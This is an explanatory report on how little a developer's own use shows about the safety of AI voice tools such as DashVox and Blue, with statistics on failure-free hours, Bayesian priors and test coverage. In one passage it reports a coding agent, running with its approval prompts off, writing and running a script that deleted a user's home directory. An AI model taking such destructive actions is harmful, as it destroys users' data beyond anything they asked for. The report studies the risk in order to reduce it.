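# How Much Evidence a Builder's Own Field Testing Gives About an AI Tool's Safety

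## What a builder's field test and a formal evaluation are

Many AI tools now come from a single developer or a team of three or four people. These builders often try a tool themselves for days or weeks, at their desks or on their way to work, and release it when nothing has gone wrong. Software companies call this dogfooding. It finds plenty of faults, but it is harder to say how much it shows about safety, especially when the failures in question are rare and serious.

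In a *builder's field test*, the person who made a tool uses it in real conditions, without a protocol, a comparison group or outside observers. In a *formal evaluation*, testers fix the method, measures and pass criteria in advance, then run the test on chosen participants or cases.

The builder is an unusual test subject because he knows which phrases the speech recogniser mishears, knows what the tool is probably doing when it goes quiet, and wants it to work. Participants in a formal evaluation normally haven't used the tool before, and someone else scores them.

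Fixing a test's rules in advance matters because the builder has an interest in the result. Suppose a developer, three weeks into driving with a voice app, brakes hard while dictating a message. Without a written rule, he decides afterwards whether to blame the app or the car in front, knowing which answer lets him release the product. A protocol would have settled beforehand how hard the braking must be to count, how many such events the tool may cause before it fails the test, and when the test ends. Without a set end, a builder tends to stop once a run of days without incidents has made him confident.

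A builder mostly has his memory and a list of repaired bugs to go on. A formal evaluation also logs the trials in which nothing went wrong, so an outsider can divide the number of failures by the amount of use. If the builder makes a comparison, it is with his memory of how driving felt the month before, whereas a formal evaluation uses a baseline such as the same drivers on the same road without the tool.

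Self-use still has value as research. Designers have turned it into a method called autobiographical design, which Desjardins (2018) discusses using Neustaedter and Sengers's definition, "design research drawing on extensive, genuine usage" by the people who build the system. The method suits long studies of homes, self-tracking and wearables, and it centers on the researcher's own experience. It is a good way to learn what a tool is like to live with, but not a good way to find out whether the tool injures one user in ten thousand.

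### Failure, exposure and failure rate

In this report, a *failure* is an event in which the tool causes harm or a dangerous situation, either through its actions or through its effect on the user's attention. Near misses count, so it is a failure if a driver runs a red light because he is listening to a spoken summary, even if the junction is empty. A misheard word is not a failure unless it leads to danger.

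*Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, counted in hours, miles, trips or tasks. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Someone who drives two hours a day, five days a week, drives for 40 hours in four weeks. If the app is in use for only a quarter of that time, the exposure is 10 hours, and the other 30 hours provide no information about the app. If the true failure rate is one per 1,000 hours of use, the expected number of failures in those four weeks is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01.

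### DashVox and its two hazards

Zante (2026), in *Voice control coding agents on your machine via smartwatch / CarPlay*, announced DashVox, an app for directing coding agents by voice, on 1 June 2026. (A coding agent is an AI program, such as Claude Code or Codex, that writes and runs code on a computer with limited supervision.) Zante oversees coding-agent tooling at PayPal. He built the app because he drives two hours a day between San Francisco and the company's headquarters and could not use his own computer on the way. The first version was for CarPlay, Apple's system for using phone apps on a car's display. CarPlay apps may use only templates that Apple has approved, according to AppleInsider's *AI agents are coming to CarPlay but they're not getting the keys*. He made the Apple Watch version later, after a friend told him about a brother who walks around outdoors directing Claude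 Code through a collar microphone.

When the driver speaks, the app opens an SSH session (an encrypted remote login) on the driver's own computer, where the coding agent runs. A go-between agent interprets the words, passes on the job and reads back the result, which may come minutes or hours later. Meanwhile the driver can queue more messages or start other sessions. If several sessions finish at once, the app combines their results into one spoken summary. The App Store listing for DashVox advertises the CarPlay version with the phrase "hands on the wheel, eyes on the road". The app also offers a raw shell mode, which lets the user send terminal commands directly to the remote machine.

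Zante does not report a safety test in the launch post, the App Store listing or his comment on the DashVox page at Product Hunt, a site for new products. He also does not claim that his own driving has shown the app to be safe, so it would be unfair to accuse him of making a bad argument. DashVox is useful here because its public record is typical of a self-tested tool. The record covers the motive, the architecture, the price (free), the handling of login credentials, a request for honest feedback, an average of five stars from two ratings, and release notes, one of which describes a fix for a CarPlay audio fault. It does not include the number of hours driven with the app, messages sent at the wheel or close calls, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

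Zante mentioned that Google's Play Store requires twelve beta testers for the Android version, and that he was not sure he knew that many Android users. Twelve testers would bring in other cars and habits, but they would still have no agreed measure of what counts as a failure and nothing to compare their drives with.

The app has two separate hazards. The first is that a driver thinking about a bug report may not notice when the traffic ahead stops, even if the software works perfectly. The second is that the agent may run a harmful command on the remote machine, which would do the same damage whether or not the user was driving. Illinois Tech's guide *Claude Code* explains that the usual protection is for the agent to ask for approval before it edits files, runs shell commands, deletes things or makes network requests. A user who switches these prompts off has no chance to stop a mistaken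 deletion.

The risk of a collision and the risk of a destructive command should be assessed separately because exposure to them is measured in different units. Hours or miles of driving suit the collision risk, while tasks or commands suit the other, and a single spoken sentence may set off dozens of commands. The remedies also differ, since a backup can restore a deleted directory but does nothing about a collision.

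They also conflict. Approving each command by ear takes the driver's attention, but switching the prompts off removes the main safeguard on the computer. DashVox leaves that choice to its users, who can set the agent's options separately for each computer. A test that measured only driving safety might well count the missing prompts as an improvement.

### Blue and the driving advertisement

The four-person start-up behind Blue, a voice assistant, had to deal publicly with the question of people using it while driving. The company introduced Blue in September 2025 with Bud, a small USB-C plug that acts as an input device for an iPhone and can tap, swipe and type in any app. The launch text featured driving first, with requests such as "Catch me up on Slack" and "Pay the power bill from my email".

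*How We Shipped 100 Hardware Units in Under Eight Weeks*, by the hardware founder Hossain, gives an unusually full record of the device's development. In the second week he had a rough unit that he could live with for a day. By the fourth he had a prototype that survived being carried in a backpack, and in the sixth he checked a pilot run of four units for fit, feel and simple reliability. He had defined "done" at the outset as 100 identical working units that people could plug in and use without further instruction, and he got there in 55 days. This was a demanding pass criterion, but it concerned manufacture, and his week-by-week account includes no test with a driver. The company's page at the investor Y Combinator, *Blue*, recommends the product as "already in real-world use", which is evidence that people find it useful.

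Hossain's post drew admiration on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, but also a long argument about the advertisement. In the copy of the thread on frontpage, a user called schmichael asked the company to stop encouraging people to multitask while driving. Hossain agreed that builders should look for ways to limit this, and asked for other uses, such as helping people with motor disabilities. Another user, marxism, who contributes to a similar tool, defended him, saying that founders lead with driving because demonstrations of voice control at the wheel get five to ten times the clicks of any other. That explains the advertisement but doesn't make the product safer. A third user, gpm, replied that the founders had made a two-minute film of the product being used at the wheel.

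The more interesting disagreement was about what Blue would replace. One commenter, citizenpaul, argued that bored drivers on empty roads will do other things anyway, so a product that cuts the distraction even a little does some good. Another, rkomorn, pointed out that it might also tempt people who now leave the phone alone because handling it feels too distracting. Both effects are plausible, and they work in opposite directions. Finding out which is larger would require comparing people's driving with Blue to what the same people would have done without it, but nobody in the thread, including Hossain, had measurements of anyone driving with Blue.

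### How many agents come with published safety results

Large developers publish more than this, though less than their resources would allow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, recording 45 items of information on each from public sources and correspondence with the companies. Only four had a system card (a published report on a system's safety and testing) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. According to the project's website, the AI Agent Index, developers had disclosed no safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour for nine of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index*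 (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had likewise found ample information on what agents can do but little on how developers manage the risks.

These figures count only what companies published, and a company may test thoroughly but keep the results to itself. Staufer and colleagues therefore distinguish "None found", their label for an empty entry, from a confirmed "None". They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments in only four of the 30 cases. The survey also leaves out tools like DashVox. To qualify, an agent had to be general-purpose and to have either heavy public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth a billion dollars or more, or a developer belonging to one of several industry safety groups. People who build tools alone presumably publish even less, but this can't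 be confirmed from the index.

The tests an agent's maker has run give some evidence about the safety of a small developer's tool that relies on it, but they may not cover the way people use that tool. Claude Code, which DashVox can direct, was the only system for which Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight of their safety items. They warn, however, that an agent's risks depend on the tools it has and the setting in which people use it, and that documents about the underlying model alone may give false assurance. A report on Claude Code used at a desk doesn't show what happens when its user is driving at 65 miles an hour and hears the results instead of reading them.

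### The inference and its four premises

When formal results are missing, builders rely on their own experience. Tsai (2025) quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who had run Claude Code for two months on an ordinary Mac with its permission prompts switched off, although Anthropic's documentation reserves that setting for isolated environments without internet access. Steinberger admitted that a rogue prompt could in theory destroy his system, and kept hourly backups for that reason, "but after two months I've had zero incidents". In the Hacker News thread about his post, *Claude Code Is My Computer* (behnamoh, 2025), a user called TechDebtDevin reported that Claude, running with the prompts off while building a small to-do app, had written and run a script that deleted his home directory. He also had backups. Neither account gives a failure rate, but the second shows that serious damage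 was possible even though Steinberger had seen none.

People inferred safety from a clean record long before AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger disaster, people explained away data showing erosion in cold weather because earlier flights had succeeded. The term in the title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Willison (2025) summarises her idea as organisations getting away with relaxed standards and starting to build them into their culture. Each month without an incident then makes further shortcuts easier to justify.

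Put at its shortest, the inference runs "I used it, nothing happened, so it is safe." It needs four premises:

1. The hours of use are enough for the failure rate that matters.
2. Later use will resemble the use that the builder tested.
3. The builder would have noticed any failures and reported them.
4. What the builder watched stands for the harm.

The rate in the first premise depends on how bad the failure is. People will put up with a misheard word every hour but not a crash every thousand hours, and a month of commuting is much more likely to reveal the misheard words. The second premise concerns other people, other roads and later versions of the software, so one man's commute can't establish it, however many hours he drives.

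The last two premises are easy to confuse. One can fail because the builder doesn't notice a problem. He is likely to notice a deleted home directory, but he may not notice that an agent has copied a password to the wrong place, and a distracted driver who failed to see a pedestrian may never learn that one was there. The fourth premise can fail even if the builder notices everything he looks for. If he reports that he never felt distracted, he may be right about the feeling, but he is using it as a substitute for data on crashes.

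## What hours without a failure show about rare failures

The calculations below test the first premise, that the builder's hours are enough for the failure rate that matters. They assume in his favor that he had the app on for all the hours he counts, that he noticed every failure, and that other people will use the app exactly as he does.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one use safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester with n clean uses behind him can ask how high p could be before such a run became surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

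(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, which gives the *rule of three*:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 1%. The approximation is slightly high for short runs (after ten clean uses it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%) and very good for long ones. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), credit it to two papers from the early 1980s, one of them titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

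Driving isn't divided into separate trials, but the result also applies to continuous time. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, show why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program that receives K inputs an hour handles Kt inputs in t hours. If each input has probability p of causing a failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to e^(−Kpt) when p is small. If λ stands for Kp, the failure rate per hour, this chance is e^(−λt), and setting it to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t.

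| Clean hours | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Equivalent to one failure in | Chance of a run this clean if the true rate is one per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 per hour | 3.3 hours | 99% |
| 100 | 0.03 per hour | 33 hours | 90% |
| 400 | 0.0075 per hour | 133 hours | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 per hour | 3,333 hours | less than 0.01% |

The bound means that if the true failure rate were higher, a run this clean would occur less than one time in 20. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound. A builder with 400 clean hours has therefore ruled out, by the usual standard, a tool that fails more often than once in 133 hours on average. The tool could still fail once every 200 hours, since at that rate 400 clean hours would occur about one time in seven.

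Ten thousand hours would be useful, but one commuter could not realistically collect them. The twelve beta testers Google requires for an Android release would need about two years, if each drove 400 hours a year with the app on and the app never changed.

The same rule works for tasks. Steinberger didn't say how many tasks he ran in his two months without an incident, but suppose there were 20 a day, or 1,200 in all. The upper bound is then 3/1,200, or one harmful task in 400. At 20 tasks a day, that would mean a failure every 20 days on average, which is more often than people expect from a tool they call safe.

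### A clean year at the wheel

Zante's commute is two hours of driving a day, which comes to 400 hours over 200 working days. At an average of 30 mph, that is 12,000 miles. Suppose a builder drives that far with his voice app running and never has a crash.

He would probably have had no crash anyway. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, puts the US rate in 2013 at 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 526,000 miles. At that rate, he should expect 0.023 crashes in 12,000 miles. The rate was higher in a newer study of city driving by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, which compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The humans had 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000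 miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At this higher rate, the builder should expect 0.049 crashes in his year.

Part of the gap may come from how people count crashes. In the national figure, a collision between two cars is one crash even though it involves two drivers, so a driver's chance of being in a crash is higher than one in 526,000 miles. Using one figure or the other makes little difference to the argument.

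If the app has no effect on his driving, the chance of a clean year is e^(−0.023), or 97.7%. If the app doubles his crash rate, the chance is e^(−0.046), or 95.5%. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another, is 95.5 divided by 97.7, or about 0.98. A ratio of 1 would mean that the clean year was no evidence either way. With the newer city rate, the ratio is 0.95.

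Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the app doubles the crash rate should lower that estimate to 49.4% after the builder's year without a crash, or to 48.8% if the calculation uses the city crash rate.

If a thousand builders each drove for a year with an app that doubled the risk of crashing, about 955 would finish the year without a crash, and each of them could truthfully report that nothing had happened. If the apps were harmless, about 977 could report the same. Even if the apps multiplied the risk by ten, nearly 800 builders would have a clean record. Those who crashed would presumably be less keen to launch, so the public would hear mostly from those who hadn't.

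A crash wouldn't be strong evidence either, because drivers with harmless apps crash too. One crash in the year would only about double the odds that the app was to blame.

These numbers overstate the evidence from the field test, because few people talk to an agent for every mile of a commute. If the app was active for a quarter of the driving, the exposure falls to 3,000 miles and the likelihood ratio rises to 0.994. A year without a death is even weaker evidence. Kalra and Paddock give 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a year of commuting contains about 0.00013 expected deaths, and the likelihood ratio for a doubling of the death rate is 0.9999.

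The builder would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash for that record to be one-twentieth as likely if the tool doubled crashes as if it had no effect. That is 131 years of commuting, or 61 at the city rate. Researchers who study real driving partly avoid this problem by counting near-crashes, which are far more common. A doubling would still matter, because it would cause about 230 extra crashes a year among ten thousand users with the same commute.

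### What a prior adds

People always know something about a tool before they test it, and the rule of three ignores that knowledge. Bayesian statistics includes it. The analyst describes uncertainty about the failure probability with a distribution, the *prior*, and then updates it with the data. The beta distribution is a convenient choice of prior. Beta(*a*, *b*) is roughly equivalent to having seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* further trials without a failure, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

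Winkler and colleagues consider a contrast agent, long used by radiologists, that causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, which seems too pessimistic for a drug of the same kind. So Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that it is no more than five times as risky. That prior carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor's 95% bound drops to 0.11% and the average estimate to 0.022%.

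The prior thus cut the bound by a factor of 16. With zero failures, an analyst can't avoid the choice by picking a "noninformative" prior, one meant to express no opinion. Statisticians use several such priors, and Winkler and colleagues found that they give very different bounds. With ten clean trials, the 95% bound can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of these priors the analyst picks. The choice matters much less once some failures have occurred, so a builder's conclusion depends most on what he already believed when his record is clean.

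For a failure rate per mile or per hour, the gamma distribution is used in the same way as the beta. Someone might start with a prior equivalent to one crash in 526,000 miles, about what the national record would suggest for a driver with a harmless app. The builder's 12,000 crash-free miles would move that estimate to one in 538,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

Winkler and colleagues also object to treating the upper bound as the cautious choice in every calculation. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that figure in Bayes' theorem, for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, gives a 1.8% chance that Casey had it. Using the average of a reasonable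 prior, updated for the 13,000 babies, gives 5.3%. The supposedly cautious bound made the disorder look about a third as likely. Similarly, when a voice app is compared with handling a phone, a pessimistic bound on the phone's risk makes the app look better than it should.

### The chance of lasting as long again

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the best-known result on clean runs of software. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of running for as long again. After 400 clean hours, the chance is 50% for another 400, 9% for another 4,000, and 4% for another 10,000.

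The result rests on a prior that gives the same weight to every equal range of failure rates, however high. A rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour gets as much weight as a rate between zero and one. (This prior is "improper" because its total weight is infinite, but the distribution after the clean run is a proper one.) Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is "rather unrealistic", and for crashes it plainly is. We know from millions of other drivers how often people crash, so we can give a driver with 400 clean hours a chance of around 95% to 98% of another 400. The 50:50 figure suits a new program about which nobody knows anything, and there it usefully corrects the feeling that a month without trouble means a year without trouble will follow.

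Their second calculation weakens the argument from failure-free hours more than the first, because it lets the observer start with substantive beliefs about the program. Suppose he has watched a program run for a thousand hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, he must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the thousand hours raised it by four percentage points. With other priors that lead to the same conclusion, the test adds even less.

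### Why fixing bugs doesn't close the gap

Butler and Finelli wrote about flight computers, which are typically required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

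Testing also improves software, because each failure exposes a bug that can be removed. Reliability growth models use the trend in failures as bugs are removed to forecast the final failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment, making the favorable assumption that the trend would continue perfectly. One program would have needed 23 bugs removed to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

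Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain cause failures rarely, and each takes longer to find than the last. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault. A month of fixing bugs has probably made a builder's app much better, but it gives him little idea of what faults remain.

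Butler and Finelli call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. At 30 mph, the national rate of road deaths is about one per three million hours of driving. An app that is not supposed to add noticeably to that rate therefore has a safety requirement close to the range where Butler and Finelli considered testing hopeless, even though nobody expects a phone app to meet an aviation standard.

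They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test. If a program gets one input a day and a tester can run ten a second, the million years shrink to 16 months. Part of a voice app can be tested this way. A builder can set an agent to work on thousands of tasks on disposable copies of a computer, and 3,000 tasks without a destructive command would bring the upper bound down to one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their own paper after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulated tasks are realistic and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. They also deny having set any fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on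 how much evidence people can feasibly collect. A builder can't speed up his own drive to work, however, so faster computers don't help him test for the attention hazard.

### Can knowledge of the design replace hours?

Builders can fairly object that they judge a tool by their knowledge of how it works as well as by hours of testing. Nobody needs ten thousand hours to be confident that an app that can only read files won't delete a directory.

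Littlewood and Strigini examined the objection and found that most versions of it justify less confidence than people hope. For example, if a developer has shipped five products, all of them safe, and we know nothing else about him, the standard Bayesian estimate that the sixth will also be safe is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. That still leaves one chance in seven of an unsafe product. The estimate also assumes that the sixth product resembles the first five, which may not be true if the sixth is a voice app for drivers and the others were desktop tools.

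*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable answer, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior, but may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is a hundred times safer than a human driver". The method uses the prior that is least favourable to the car among all those that fit the statement. This worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target death rate and the other 10% just above the highest rate that the assessor would accept.

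The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is at least as safe as a human and wants 95% confidence, which means odds of 19 to 1. The assessor therefore needs a likelihood ratio of only 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's method, which uses no prior, requires 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the ratio must be 171 and the distance rises to 476 million miles.

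So good design evidence can cut the required driving by three-quarters, while weak evidence can make the requirement stricter than the classical one. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim of better safety than the target named in the prior. If the company replaces the software after the car has driven its 69 million miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 99% sure the new version is no worse must still ask for 19 million more miles without a death. An assessor who is only 80% sure must ask for 170 million.

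If the commuter starts out 90% sure that his app has no effect on crashes, and puts the other 10% on it doubling them, he needs the same likelihood ratio of 2.1 to reach 95%. At the national crash rate, that takes 393,000 miles without a crash, or 33 years of commuting. The strong prior again reduces the miles needed by three-quarters, but the test would still take far too long to be practical.

So the 90% needs a sound basis. In Zhao and colleagues' example, it comes from simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The developer of a voice app can protect against the command hazard in a similar way, by restricting the agent to one folder, blocking deletion or keeping backups on a machine the agent can't reach. Anyone can check these barriers without waiting for an accident. The attention hazard has no comparable barrier.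 A design that keeps the driver's hands on the wheel and eyes on the road removes two known sources of danger, but no one can tell from the code how much the bug report distracts the driver. Prior knowledge about that has to come from experiments on other drivers.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how detailed the failure records are. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the conservative method to logs that record when a failure happened but not what kind it was. In such a log for a system that decides when to brake, an unnecessary stop and a missed hazard would look the same. The paper shows that these logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to make the cautious assumption at each step. A builder who remembers "a couple of glitches" has less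 detail than the coarsest logs in the paper.

They also describe a more promising use of early hours, which Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". The developer releases the system in stages, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low, and each stage without a failure justifies a slightly larger one. A builder's own driving is a sensible first stage in this plan. It can justify a second stage with a few volunteers who know what they are testing, but not a public launch.

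### Driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars faced the builder's problem on a far larger scale, and Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show they were safe by driving alone. Their basic formula also underlies the rule of three. If R is the chance of driving a mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). They then asked two harder questions: how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers.

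| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

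Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep the numbers low. They assume a constant failure rate, an exactly known human rate and, in the first row, cars that never fail. But the human rate changes over time, and in the US it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an exchange on a mailing list about system safety, the software engineer Thomas (2016) added that such calculations require test miles that cover "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human miles. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components in vehicles, still treats mileage alone as an impractical way to demonstrate the safety of driverless cars against rare catastrophes, and prefers methods that combine evidence from several sources.

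The third row is probably the most relevant to a voice app, which is more likely to change a driver's crash rate by a fifth than to double it. Detecting a change of a fifth takes tens of millions of miles. One builder would need more than 5,400 years of commuting to drive 65 million miles.

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the first figure in RAND's table. Over that distance, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had (841 fewer), and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer).

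Those numbers imply that about three serious crashes occurred where about 58 would have been normal. Because three is a small count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be impressive. The Insurance Institute's study provides an outside check on a more common kind of crash. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that the driverless cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin.

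Waymo's safety record is strong because it includes a logged distance 22,500 times the builder's year, a count of failures, and a human baseline. Even so, on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars unexpectedly drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November the department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

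According to Waymo, the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in a count of crashes, even though they were dangerous. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July, but the department found that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones.

None of this refutes the crash statistics. Waymo's published comparison uses human benchmarks for surface streets, and the company had offered Californian passengers freeway trips only since November 2025. Bryan Reimer of MIT, whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo's vehicles and software change constantly, so many of the recorded miles belong to a system that may differ from today's. A car on a city street also has no chance to fail in a freeway lane closure, so the relevant exposure for that failure is the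 time spent near lane closures, which is a tiny part of the total.

Likewise, if the builder spent two of his 400 hours going through roadworks, only those two count in the rule of three for roadworks, and the upper bound is 1.5 failures an hour.

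## Which failures personal use finds well

One failure proves that a hazard exists, as when a coding agent running with its permission prompts off deleted TechDebtDevin's home directory. A few weeks without a failure prove much less, by the rule of three, so a builder who drives with his own app for that long learns mostly from what goes wrong.

Most problems will be minor. A *fault* is any defect in the tool, whether or not it leads to a failure. Personal use mainly finds faults, some of which would have caused failures later.

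### The chance of meeting a fault

If a fault occurs on a fraction p of trips, the chance of making n trips without meeting it is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the rule of three. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The *discovery formula* gives the chance that a user meets a fault at least once. A commuter makes 20 trips in two working weeks and 400 in a year of 200 working days. If a fault occurs on one trip in ten, the chance of missing it on all 20 trips is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the commuter has an 88% chance of meeting it within two weeks.

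| How often the fault occurs | Chance of meeting it in 20 trips | Chance of meeting it in 400 trips |
|---|---|---|
| One trip in 10 | 88% | more than 99.9% |
| One trip in 100 | 18% | 98% |
| One trip in 1,000 | 2% | 33% |
| One trip in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

A builder can find the most common faults within two weeks, and most of those that occur about once in a hundred trips by the end of the year. But the builder would need about 2,100 trips, or more than five years of use, to have an 88% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 1,000 trips.

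The builder also has to recognise the fault when it happens. If he recognises the one-in-ten fault only half the time, his chance of finding it in 20 trips falls from 88% to 64%.

### What a few testers find

Usability researchers have used the same formula for more than 30 years to decide how many people to test. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies of software, including a word processor, a calendar and a telephone banking system. In five of the studies, experimenters watched people use the software. In the other six, evaluators inspected it against established design principles. If an interface has N problems, and one person reveals the average problem with probability λ, then i people together reveal

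N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

On average, one person found 31% of the problems (λ = 0.31). At that rate, five people find 84%. Virzi had similarly reported in 1992 that four or five people were enough to find 80% of the problems. This work led many designers to adopt the rule that five users are enough.

A builder testing alone is one user, however many trips he makes. More trips help him find faults that depend on the trip, such as a bad signal in a tunnel, but they won't reveal that the app misunderstands an accent he doesn't have.

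A builder has the advantage of expertise. When three groups of evaluators inspected a banking system's interface, the average person without usability training found 22% of the problems. The average usability specialist found 41%, and the average specialist who also knew that kind of interface found 60%. Most builders know the kind of interface they are testing but have no usability training.

λ also varies widely around its average of 0.31. For an integrated office suite, it was only 0.12, so five people would find about 47% of the problems. Fifteen people found 145 problems in that suite, and 76 of those were each found by only one person, so there were probably more to find.

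Even within one product, some problems are much easier to find than others, so using their average frequency makes testing look more thorough than it is. Suppose half the problems in an app each affect 60% of users and the other half each affect 2%. The average is 31%, so the formula predicts that five users will find 84% of the problems. They would actually find about 54%, nearly all from the common half. Fifteen users would find only about 63%.

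The share of problems a test group finds also depends on luck. For *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), Faulkner tested 60 people and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five had found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten had found 80%, and the worst group of 20 had found 95%.

With a second tester, the builder can also estimate how many problems nobody has found yet. Suppose the builder and a friend each find ten problems, and four are the same, so together they have found 16. The overlap suggests that each of them finds about 40% of the problems. Ten is 40% of 25, so about nine are still unfound. Nielsen and Landauer give this calculation, and warn that such estimates vary a lot until about six people have taken part. A builder who tests alone has no overlap to measure, so he can't tell whether his ten problems are most of the total or a small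 part of it.

### Whether the serious problems come first

Small samples are less reassuring because serious problems don't seem to show up earlier than minor ones. Virzi thought they did, and in his data the correlation between a problem's severity and the number of people who met it was 0.46, according to MeasuringU, a usability research firm. But Lewis found a correlation of only 0.06 among 15 people using office software. In nine of MeasuringU's own tests of websites and mobile apps, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.47 and averaged 0.056, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

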